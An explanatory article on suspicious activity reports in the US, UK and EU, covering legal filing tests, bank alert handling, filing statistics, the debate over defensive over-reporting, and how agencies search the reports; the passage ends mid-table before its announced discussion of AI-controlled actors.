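# Suspicious activity reports: how many are filed, how few lead to enforcement, and whether they could expose an AI-controlled actor

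## How a suspicious activity report is made and how many are filed

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other firm tells the authorities that it suspects money is linked to crime. Many EU states call it a suspicious transaction report. The firm sends it to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that analyses SARs and passes them to investigators. The FIU in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and in the United Kingdom it is the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency.

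Money laundering means making criminal money look lawful, and it usually runs through firms that can see payments the police cannot. The oldest duty under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 concerns cash. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever one person's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Filing a SAR, by contrast, depends on judgement. The US form dates from April 1996, and firms had filed more than 47 million by April 2026, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a review of the figures by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars.

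Firms now file millions of SARs a year, and few can be traced to an investigation, a seizure or a conviction. Bankers, officials and academics disagree about why. The system may also have to deal with AI-controlled actors, which its designers did not anticipate. An AI-controlled actor is an AI system that moves money without a person directing the payments. Both issues depend on what the law requires a bank to notice and what happens inside the bank once someone notices it.

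### The legal tests

The US rule for banks is section 1020.320 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file when someone conducts or attempts a transaction through it, the sum is at least $5,000 (related payments add up), and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any one of these:

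1. The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to hide that it does.
2. The customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements, for instance the CTR.
3. The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

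"Reason to suspect" covers a bank that should have noticed suspicious activity as well as one that did. The third ground is the broadest because the bank doesn't have to identify a particular crime. An unusual transaction is enough if the bank has looked for an innocent explanation and found none. Banks use this ground often. According to Forvis Mazars' tally, the most common label on 2025 reports from US banks and credit unions was suspicion about the source of the funds (9.08%), followed by transactions with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose (9.04%) and transactions below the CTR threshold (8.65%). These three labels roughly correspond to the three legal grounds.

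UK law sets no minimum sum for a suspicious activity report. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff in the "regulated sector" (banks, accountants, solicitors, estate agents, casinos and some others) must report when they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect it. Anyone else may report. Parliament never defined suspicion, so firms use the Court of Appeal's definition from *R v Da Silva* (2006): "a possibility, which is more than fanciful, that the relevant facts exist". This is a low bar, though a vague feeling of unease does not meet it. The UKFIU will not decide for a firm whether to report, according to the National Crime Agency's guidance for reporters, *Submitting a SAR* (2025). Failing to make a required report carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

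The UK test is narrower than the US one in one respect, because a UK bank must suspect laundering, meaning that the money is somebody's benefit from a crime, while a US bank can file on odd conduct alone. A UK SAR also does not count as a crime report, so a bank that learns of a fraud has to tell the police separately.

A UK bank that carries out a suspect customer's payment may itself be laundering money, because the 2002 Act makes it an offence to conceal or transfer criminal property, to help another person keep or control it, or to acquire or use it. The bank can therefore file a defence against money laundering request (DAML), a SAR that in effect asks permission to carry out a suspect transaction. If the UKFIU grants the request, the bank has a defence to those offences for that transaction only. If the UKFIU refuses, the money can be held. No answer within seven working days counts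 as consent, according to the trade publication Financial Institutions News.

Officials dislike calling a granted request "permission". The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) says that granting a request does not approve the act or establish that the money is clean. It only protects the bank from one kind of prosecution. (A DATF is the equivalent of a DAML for terrorist money.) Officials also reject vague requests. The bank must describe criminal property that already exists, name a specific future act, and have the power to stop that act if the request is refused. It cannot ask to do either one thing or another. The US rule has no equivalent. A US bank that sees laundering in progress must telephone law enforcement as well as file a report, but it decides for itself whether to let the payment go through.

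In the EU, the duty to report currently comes from Directive (EU) 2015/849, which each member state has written into its own law. Banks and other covered firms must promptly inform their FIU, on their own initiative, when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that funds of any amount come from criminal activity or are linked to terrorist financing. They must also report attempted transactions. National laws vary. In the Netherlands, for example, firms report transactions that are merely unusual, and the FIU decides which to declare suspicious. From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly to firms throughout the EU. It keeps the same basic test and lists what firms can base a suspicion on, including the size and pattern of the payments, the source and destination of the money, and whether the activity fits what the firm knows about the customer.

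### One report, from profile to database

Suppose a florist with one shop in Ohio opens a business account. US banks must run a customer identification programme and an anti-money-laundering programme, both listed in eCFR's *Rules for Banks*, so the bank checks who she is, who owns the business and what the account is for. She expects to take about $20,000 a month by card and to pay growers, a landlord and two employees. The bank records all this as her profile and rates her as low risk.

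The law's third ground depends on the profile, because a firm can't tell that a payment is unusual for a customer without some record of what is normal for that customer. UK practice has moved the same way. *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026), a newsletter by two London barristers, reports that an industry body revised its guidance in September 2026 to ask firms to have policies for spotting unusually large or complex transactions. The guidance defines "unusually" as out of the ordinary given what the firm knows about the customer, its business and its risk profile. The Treasury has not yet approved the guidance.

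Two years later, the florist's account receives three wires totalling $120,000 from companies that have nothing to do with flowers, and most of the money leaves within a day. The bank's monitoring software checks each day's transactions against a set of rules, one of which compares incoming money with the customer's expected turnover. The wires trigger that rule, and the software raises an alert, which is a warning inside the bank. Staff can raise alerts too, for example when a cashier finds a customer's story odd. At this point no authority knows about the wires, and most alerts go no further.

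An analyst picks up the alert, often one of dozens that day. She reads the account history, looks up the companies that sent the money, checks for earlier alerts and searches public records. If she finds an explanation, for example that the florist sold a second property and the senders are the buyer's lawyers and lender, she writes a short note and closes the alert. If she finds nothing to explain the wires, she passes the case to a more senior investigator, who may ask the florist about them without revealing why.

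An analyst sees only the transactions that cross her own bank. In September 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, published a review of 35 firms and their "money mules", people whose accounts criminals use to pass money along. According to Clare and Clifford's summary, fraud proceeds usually went through two or three mule accounts before the criminals cashed out. A bank in the middle of such a chain sees money arrive and leave, but has to guess where it originally came from and where it will end up. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows US banks to share information with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. About 65,480 SARs mentioned such an exchange in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about 1.4% of the SARs filed that year.

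If the florist's wires still make no sense, the investigator recommends a report, and a compliance officer or a committee decides whether to file it. In the US, the bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect to name. The form has fields for names, dates of birth, account numbers and amounts, and a free-text narrative where the bank explains who did what and why it looks wrong.

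In its guidance, the National Crime Agency warns UK firms that a SAR may not appear in relevant searches if details are entered only in the narrative. It also asks for the reference numbers of earlier SARs on the same people, because investigators may otherwise miss the connection. UK firms cannot attach documents to a SAR and must keep within a character limit. A US bank keeps its supporting documents for five years and must give them to law enforcement or its examiners on request.

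The UK form also has a field for whether the police are already interested in the customer. A court order for account records often leads a bank to review that customer, and the bank may then file a report. The UKFIU tells firms not to "inherit" suspicion in this way, and not to file solely because of an order. The field matters for measuring what SARs achieve, because a report prompted by a police investigation did not start that investigation, even if the report is in the file when the case ends in a conviction.

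The florist's SAR is now in a national database. FinCEN lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search its database. The UKFIU's holds more than 4.7 million reports, and accredited officers can search each one for six years after it is filed, except for some sensitive categories. FIU staff pick out some reports and send them to specialists. In the year to March 2025 the UKFIU passed 1,101 SARs to counter-terrorism police, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The florist's SAR will more likely stay in the database. It may come up the following month, when a detective searches for one of the companies that sent the wires, or no investigator may ever read it.

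### Why most alerts are false

Analysts close nearly all alerts without filing a report. Estimates range from 95% to 98%, but little evidence supports them. A 2018 Reuters commentary gave both figures as general statements about the industry, 95% for alerts that analysts dismiss at first review and 98% for alerts that never lead to a SAR. Companies that sell newer monitoring software often quote such figures, and they benefit if banks believe the older software performs that badly. Neither FinCEN nor the UKFIU includes alerts in its annual totals.

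The closest thing to a count comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, which surveyed 19 of them. Together they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts (4%). Because one SAR can draw on several alerts, the share of alerts that contributed to a report may be higher than 4%. The figure fits the range, but it covers only 19 banks that volunteered, and the data are nearly a decade old.

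Even good software can produce a rate like that, because few customers launder money. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts are used for laundering, and its software flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 accounts. Analysts then face 2,088 alerts, about 96% of them false. If the bank halved the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags to 1%, about 92% of the alerts would still be false. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

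An alert is called "false" when an analyst chooses not to file a report on it, which does not prove that the activity was innocent. Some closed alerts will have been laundering with a good cover story, and some filed reports will have been about legitimate activity, such as a property sale that nobody managed to explain. A bank can loosen its rules to spend less time on honest customers, but it will then miss more real cases. It cannot easily measure how many, because it rarely learns which of its suspicions were right.

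### Secrecy, and why banks rarely hear back

US banks and the people who work for them may not disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse, cite the rule and tell FinCEN about the request. A bank may still share the underlying facts, for example by handing over a customer's statements or by discussing her wires with another bank when the two are preparing a joint report, as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns that a report exists. The rule in eCFR also binds officials. A government body may disclose a SAR only when its official duties under the Bank Secrecy Act require it, and a request from a private litigant never qualifies.

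Reports are kept secret because a customer who learns of one can move the money or the evidence. Secrecy also protects the employee who wrote the report. US law adds protection from liability, so the florist cannot win damages from the bank for reporting her, even if she was innocent.

In the UK, telling a customer about a suspicious activity report can be a crime, known as tipping off. Prosecutors seldom bring the charge. Clare and Clifford describe *R v Osmond*, on which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2026, as a rare example that also bears on when a person has a "reasonable excuse" for not reporting. Prosecutions may be rare because staff obey the rule or because breaches go undetected, and there are too few cases to tell which.

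Banks hear little about the reports they file, and secrecy alone does not explain why. The filing bank already knows that the report exists, and the US rule leaves officials some room to discuss it when their duties call for that, but it does not require them to reply. In the UK, the UKFIU tells firms that it cannot give progress updates or specific feedback on individual SARs because its caseloads are very high. It received nearly 2,400 SARs a day in 2024-25. FinCEN receives about 13,000 a day.

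The way investigators use the reports also makes it hard to learn what a report led to. A detective who finds the florist's SAR in a search two years after the bank filed it has no particular reason to tell the bank, and has a good reason not to if the case is still open. The eventual result may also come in a case against a different suspect in another city, where the florist's SAR helped in some small way that nobody recorded.

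Banks therefore rely on indirect signs of how their reports were used. A request for the supporting papers shows that somebody read the report. In the UK, a refused DAML shows that somebody took it seriously enough to stop the money. US agencies can also ask institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for named suspects in terrorism or laundering cases. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 subjects, and got 64,259 positive responses. FinCEN also meets with banks about particular crimes, including fentanyl and fraud, and counts these meetings among its "critical feedback loops". The meetings can teach a bank what to look for, but they won't tell it whether its suspicion about a particular customer was right.

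### How many reports, and from whom

US filings have risen every year since fiscal 2022. The figures below are FinCEN's, in millions, for fiscal years that run from October to September.

| Type of report | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARs | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| CTRs | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 21.5 |

The number of SARs filed grew by about 12% over the three years, and more than half of that growth came in the first year. CTRs outnumber SARs by more than four to one, as one would expect, because filing a CTR depends on the amount of cash, not on judgement.

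Forvis Mazars, also using FinCEN data, gives a lower US figure of just over 4.105 million SARs for calendar 2025, a record and 7.99% more than in 2024. This is about 700,000 below FinCEN's total for fiscal 2025, and the different reporting periods are unlikely to explain the gap because they share nine months. The growth rate implies about 3.8 million SARs for calendar 2024, against FinCEN's 4.7 million for fiscal 2024, so the gap was larger the year before. A difference in what the two totals count would explain the gap, but neither FinCEN nor Forvis Mazars accounts for it. FinCEN's fiscal-year figure is the one to use for trends.

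In the calendar-year count, banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million reports, or 53% of the total. The rest came from six other groups of firms, including money transmitters, casinos and securities firms.

UK filings have been flatter. The UKFIU received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, 0.6% fewer than the year before, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners. The peak was about 901,000 in 2021-22, according to *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, from the payments news site The Paypers. The National Crime Agency's *Publications* page now lists a 2026 annual report, so these are no longer the newest numbers. Despite their different legal tests, the two countries file at similar rates, about 14 SARs per thousand people in the US and 13 in the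 UK.

About 84% of the UK reports came from what the National Crime Agency calls the banking sector, which includes building societies, card issuers and e-money firms (app-based payment companies that hold customers' balances without a full banking licence). The share rises to about 86% if it includes some 18,500 reports that banks and building societies sent by an older route as it closed. Banks with a full licence filed some 520,000 reports across both routes, or 60% of the total.

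The agency's tables also show which firms asked for a defence. The rows below cover reports sent through the new online portal, which received nearly 98% of the year's SARs.

| Type of firm | SARs | Of which DAMLs | DAML share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5% |
| E-money and e-payment firms | 141,457 | 9,723 | 7% |
| Building societies | 68,620 | 4,183 | 6% |
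| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 14,153 | 107 | 1% |
| Accountants | 5,957 | 401 | 7% |
| Casinos | 4,647 | 720 | 15% |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59% |
| Estate and letting agents | 890 | 454 | 51% |

Solicitors and estate agents file very few SARs, and more than half of those they do file are requests for a defence against money laundering (DAML) to cover a pending deal. A solicitor who suspects the buyer's money must either complete the purchase, which could be a crime, or walk away. Banks mostly report payments that have already gone through, for which a DAML is no use, and the law exempts them from asking for one in some routine cases, such as running a customer's account. Across all firms, the UK Financial Intelligence Unit received 57,666 DAML requests, or one in fifteen SARs.

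Cryptocurrency exchanges barely use DAMLs, but the number of reports they file each month rose from 668 in April 2024 to 2,144 the following February, before falling to 1,260 in March. In a year, the agency received only 336 reports from dealers in high-value goods, 28 from art dealers and two from barristers. Private individuals, who have no duty to report, sent in 483.

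## The view that defensive filing buries the useful reports

Investigators can trace few results to SARs, and one explanation is that banks file too many of them. A bank that fears a penalty reports transactions it doesn't really suspect, and investigators then miss the reports that matter among those that don't. Officials call this defensive filing. Compliance officers also call the results "cover-my-ass reports", according to Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*

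People who hold this view propose different remedies. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006, journal version 2011), the economist Előd Takáts suggested smaller fines or a fee on each report. US bank associations, including the Bank Policy Institute, want regulators to judge banks on how useful their reports are. Ronald Pol, who studies financial crime policy, calls the whole anti-laundering effort "the world's least effective policy experiment". According to Jensen and colleagues, he estimates that authorities seize less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and he faults governments for measuring activity, such as reports filed, more than results. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would repeal the Bank Secrecy Act.

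### What a bank risks by not filing

Suppose the analyst handling the Ohio florist's $120,000 thinks it probably came from a property sale but can't confirm it. If the bank reports her and she is innocent, it loses very little. She cannot win damages, and no regulator fines a bank for reporting an honest customer. The form takes a compliance officer half an hour to three hours, according to a FinCEN estimate that Takáts cites. If the bank closes the alert and the florist turns out to be moving drug money, an examiner may find the closed alert years later and ask why nobody reported it.

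The penalty can reach billions of dollars. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with the Justice Department, FinCEN and two bank regulators, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). FinCEN's own settlement was for $1.3 billion, its largest ever against a deposit-taking bank. Eighteen years earlier, the largest fine Takáts mentioned was the $50 million AmSouth Bank paid for failing to file SARs.

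FinCEN found that TD had failed to file SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. One customer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $400 million through the bank between 2017 and 2021, mostly in cash that he often carried into branches in bags. He later pleaded guilty to money laundering. Under the settlement, a monitor will oversee the bank for four years, and a consultant will search old transactions for SARs the bank should have filed. Reviewers will also assess which employees took part in the failures or did not pass on what they knew, a condition FinCEN had never imposed before. Compliance officers at other banks could reasonably conclude that a missed report might count against them personally.

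TD's failures went far beyond honest misjudgement, however. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that the bank left about $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, told branches to stop sending in internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes executives who put a "flat cost paradigm", a limit on spending, ahead of fixing known risks. The case is therefore weak evidence that regulators punish careful banks for reasonable decisions not to file.

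Takáts answers that although regulators formally fine a bank for lacking proper procedures, they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious. A careful bank cannot know which of its closed alerts will later look suspicious, so it still has a reason to file.

### Why higher fines can destroy information

Takáts turned this incentive into a model with two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction that may or may not be laundering. Events run in this order:

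1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it doesn't, it learns nothing and cannot report.
2. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low. Laundering is more likely after a high signal, but neither signal is certain.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it a little.
4. The government sees only whether a report exists. It cannot see the signal. It then decides how hard to investigate.
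5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report.

A bank that has monitored will file whenever the fine it expects exceeds the cost of filing:

*chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it without a report × fine > cost of filing*

In an invented example, filing a report costs the bank $200, and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that nobody reports. The chance of laundering is 30% after a high signal and 1% after a low one.

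With a fine of $5,000, the bank expects to lose $75 by staying silent about a high signal, so it reports nothing and has no reason to monitor. With a fine of $100,000, it expects to lose $1,500 by staying silent about a high signal and $50 about a low one, so it files only on high signals and each report is informative to the government. With a fine of $1 million, it expects to lose $500 even on a low signal, so it files on everything.

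Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers with high signals and 1,000 with low ones, and the government can investigate 200 reports, which it picks at random.

| | Fine of $100,000 | Fine of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Launderers among them | 300 | 310 |
| Share of reports that are true | 30% | 15.5% |
| Launderers found in 200 investigations | 60 | 31 |

The higher fine doubles the filings and gets ten more launderers reported, but the government catches 29 fewer because it cannot tell the new reports from the old ones.

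In the extreme case the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none. So as fines increase from zero, prosecutions rise and then fall back to their starting level. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve economists use to argue that tax rates above some point bring in less revenue. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because banks have paid to monitor transactions and file reports that give the government no information.

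One remedy is to lower the fine, in the example back to $100,000. The other is to charge for each report. If the fine stays at $1 million and the government adds a fee of $400, a report costs the bank $600. That is more than the $500 it expects to lose by not reporting a low signal and far less than the $15,000 it expects to lose by not reporting a high one, so the bank goes back to filing only on high signals. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since their purpose is to put a price on each extra report. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines.

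In the simplest version of the model, a fee is necessary only when filing is so cheap compared with monitoring that any fine large enough to get a bank to monitor also leads it to report everything. In a more realistic version, where suspicion comes in degrees, a fee is generally necessary. Takáts adds that technology is likely to make reports cheaper to file, which encourages over-reporting and strengthens the case for a fee.

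He also finds, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when more is at stake, so it uncovers more unreported laundering, and the same fine has a stronger effect on the bank. In the example, if the government uncovered 25% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the $100,000 fine would be enough to make the bank report everything. By this reasoning, Congress was wrong to toughen penalties in the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001.

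All of this depends on the fourth step, where the government sees only that a report exists. If the bank could mark its 1,000 strong reports as strong, investigators would start with those and still find 60 launderers. Real SARs include amounts, labels and a narrative, so a bank can show how worried it is.

The US law firm Adams and Reese interviewed Maisha Horton, a senior official in the Atlanta office of the IRS's criminal investigators, for its article *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026). Her agency downloads thousands of SARs a month in large districts and has to sort them quickly. She wants a narrative that explains why the bank is worried, and a bare phrase such as "suspected money laundering" helps her little. The article attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners. A bank that files to protect itself has little reason to spend an extra hour on the narrative,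 so many real reports may lack information, as in the model, even though the form has room for it. Horton's account also suggests that needless reports can hurt a bank, since a sudden surge of weak SARs after an enforcement action may make examiners doubt its controls.

The model also leaves out any later use of a report. In the model, the government investigates at once or not at all, so a SAR has no value if it sits in a database until a detective searches for the name.

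### What happened when the pressure rose

Takáts compared his predictions with US figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 from 2001 to 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed flat. In 2005 FinCEN worried that firms had come to think the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, regardless of suspicion. The pattern fits the theory, but the figures cover one country for a few years and don't separate the effect of fines from other causes. For example, if investigators moved to terrorism cases after September 2001, that would also have reduced later prosecutions, though it can't explain why they peaked in 1999.

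*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) gives the theory more support by comparing the United States and the Netherlands after both had moved from fixed reporting rules towards relying on banks' judgement. US bank SARs rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, while the rate of laundering convictions fell. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, and convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Penalties were much larger in the United States, where banks paid between $24 million and $80 million in the cases the paper lists. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and most Dutch fines were between €175 and €11,250.

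Several other changes could have produced the Dutch result:

- Money transfer firms sent 88% of Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year, to 214,040.
- In 2005 the Netherlands raised one of the fixed thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut reports whatever bankers feared.
- Laundering became a separate crime in Dutch law only in 2001, so convictions started from a low base.
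- The Dutch FIU checks each report against police, tax and social security records, and it judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the FIU's own work.

Unger and van Waarden agree with Takáts about the incentive but doubt that the United States could act on his advice. They see heavy penalties as part of a legal culture that relies on punishment and lawsuits, with 373 lawyers per 100,000 people compared with 84 in the Netherlands. They do not expect Congress or the courts to make an exception for banks.

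The Dutch exception did not last, either. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since described a sharp rise in the number of unusual transactions that banks report, and says that its powers to enforce the rules have grown over the years. The theory predicts such a rise, but one would also expect it if Dutch banks had been reporting too little before.

UK firms filed 47 SARs for every €1 billion of banking assets in 2017, about six times the French and German rates, according to Vedrenne's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Varies Significantly Across Europe* (2019), an article for the trade news site of the anti-laundering association ACAMS. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, has criticised British firms for swamping investigators with defensive reports. But *It is best to say nothing at all*, a study that draws on interviews with compliance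 staff at UK financial firms, attributes much of the over-reporting and poor quality to a widespread misunderstanding of the tipping-off offence. Better training might correct that misunderstanding, but lower fines would do little about it.

In Italy, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years 2009 to 2012, after the country asked banks to rely more on their own judgement. They conclude that banks lowered the amount of evidence they needed before filing and that needless reports increased. Their best evidence is the share of analysed laundering reports that the Italian FIU dismissed:

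| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share dismissed | 7.5% | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The early rise looks like crying wolf, but it lasted only two years. The researchers attribute the later fall to a new computer system at the FIU. If so, better processing made up for worse reports. Banks may also have learned the new rules.

The rest of the study is less solid. It measures how much evidence a bank demands using the number of reports the bank files relative to local crime, so the measure falls whenever filings rise, even if the bank's standards haven't changed. The argument also needs a negative link between that measure and the laundering rate, but the printed estimates are positive. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues further infer from their model that banks missed fewer real cases after they began demanding less evidence, because nobody can count the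 cases that banks miss. If they are right, Italy got more unhelpful reports but also more deterrence.

### Banks that file too little

Other research on Italian banks found that pressure can improve reporting. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, including both high-risk and weak ones. Inspections had this effect mainly when the supervisor followed up with action ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

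This result shows that more reports need not mean worse ones, but it does not refute Takáts. In his model, pressure helps until fines become excessive, and a letter of reprimand is far milder than a $1.3 billion penalty. The researchers could not separate fines from milder measures, so their result provides little evidence about penalties on the American scale.

Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, estimated how many reports each Italian bank would normally file in each province, given its business there, the local laundering risk and the local economy. A bank far below its estimate may be failing to report things it should. They found that banks' filing did not necessarily fit the crying wolf theory. Jensen and colleagues read the work as a possible sign of "substantial under-reporting of high-risk STRs by selected banks". The estimates are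 based on what banks actually file, so a bank might also fall short because its competitors file too much.

Over-reporting and under-reporting can exist in the same country, and even in the same bank. A bank can file hundreds of routine reports about cash deposits and none about a valuable client. The crying wolf model cannot show this, because Takáts treats banks as honest but unsure informants and sets their income from the transaction at zero, whereas real banks earn money from the customers they are supposed to report. In 2013, FinCEN fined TD Bank for failing to file SARs in connection with the Ponzi scheme run by the Florida lawyer Scott Rothstein, and the bank still filed too few for the next ten years. Smaller fines might persuade a nervous bank to file fewer weak reports, but they would also reduce the pressure on a bank like TD to report its customers.

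### Searches without a warrant

FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its database in fiscal 2025, and none of them needed a judge's approval. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) argues that all of them should have required a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. This objection would apply even if every SAR were accurate.

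Congress made banks report their customers on the theory that crime would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthony argues that if this were true, the reports would start investigations, but he estimates that only about 275 IRS criminal investigations began with one in fiscal 2025. He concludes that the reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect and could ask a judge for the bank's records instead. He recalls a panel at which William Fox, a former FinCEN director, said the FBI had told him that the database was a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony also compares these results with the cost to firms, which LexisNexis, a seller of compliance products, estimates at $59 billion a year.

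US courts do not accept the constitutional claim. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in records that belong to their bank, so Anthony is arguing about what the law should be. Police need probable cause to get a warrant, so they cannot use one to find a customer whom nobody yet suspects. How much investigators would lose under his proposal depends on how many cases start with a report and how often a database search reveals an account they would not have known to ask about. The 63.9 million figure does not settle either question, because it counts searches rather than people and includes searches by regulators as well as police.

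Fixing defensive filing would not satisfy Anthony. About three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025 were currency transaction reports (CTRs), so smaller fines for missed SARs would leave the database with most of the records he objects to.

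## The view that the reports pay off as a searchable record

The agencies that use SARs treat them mainly as entries in a database. On this view, a SAR may go unread for years before a detective uses it to learn which bank a suspect uses, so counting new cases per report filed misses most of the reports' value. FinCEN, the FBI and the UK's National Crime Agency defend the reports in roughly these terms. So does IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the branch of the US tax authority that investigates tax crime and money laundering. Its chief, Guy Ficco, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in a press release from the IRS (2026).

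If the agencies are right, defensive filing does less harm than Takáts feared. A detective who already has a name can search for it without reading needless reports about other people. Even a report filed only to satisfy an examiner records the customer's name, address and account number, though its narrative may be too thin to explain what the bank found odd.

### How a search works

Suppose that two years after the Ohio florist's bank reported her, a detective in Michigan starts investigating a company that issues fake invoices. He searches for the company's name and finds the SAR about the florist, because the company sent her one of the three wires. He also finds a SAR from the company's own bank, which gives the owner's name and home address. He then searches for the address and finds a third SAR, from a money transmitter, about a man who gave the same address under another name.

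Each of the three firms saw one payment or customer it couldn't explain. The detective now has three accounts, a second name to check and a florist he had never heard of, who may be a launderer or may have been used by one.

The SARs themselves stay out of court. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to treat them like information from a confidential source, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The detective uses the SARs to find out whom to ask for records, and a bank must hand over the documents behind a SAR without a subpoena. Without SARs, he might need surveillance or informants to learn where the company banks. He would then need a prosecutor to obtain a subpoena, and the records might reveal more banks to subpoena. An official told GAO that this can take weeks to months.

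GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and IRS-CI, and about 57% answered. It estimated that 72% of those who had conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include SARs and CTRs. At least 74% of those who had used the reports said they had no other source for the same information, or only a less efficient one.

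This is the best answer to Anthony's proposal that investigators should get warrants instead, since a warrant is little use to a detective who doesn't know which bank to serve it on. Agencies can already ask banks, through FinCEN, to search for a suspect's accounts, which partly substitutes for the reports. Banks have 14 days to report a match, but the requests cover only terrorism and money laundering. Wider requests would find the company's accounts without storing reports on people nobody suspects, though they wouldn't show the detective that three firms had found the activity strange.

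Computers do much of the searching. The FBI and the IRS keep their own copies of the database, and an FBI system checks the reports against open cases every month and emails the agents about any matches. Users can also set alerts for new reports on a person. Teams of federal, state and local investigators, covering all 94 US judicial districts, also meet monthly to read new SARs from their area and look for cases to open.

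The UK has been rebuilding its search system, and more than 1,600 officials now use the new one, according to UKFIU's magazine, *SARs in Action* (2026). A specialist team that the Home Office set up in 2020 looks for SARs that could help police across England and Wales. The team has "caused or been instrumental in" almost 150 arrests and has achieved 40 convictions, with more cases still in the courts. It has recovered more than £5.8 million and has another £14.5 million detained.

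### What the American agencies count

FinCEN gives these figures for fiscal 2025. A "filing" means any Bank Secrecy Act report, usually a SAR or a CTR.

| Measure | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Searches of the database | 63.9 million |
| Of which through agencies' own systems | 61.4 million |
| Of which through FinCEN's search tool | 2.5 million |
| IRS-CI cases that staff searched against the data | 94% |
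| IRS-CI cases opened with a filing tied to the main subject | 88.6% |
| FBI arrests of subjects tied to a filing | 5,957 |

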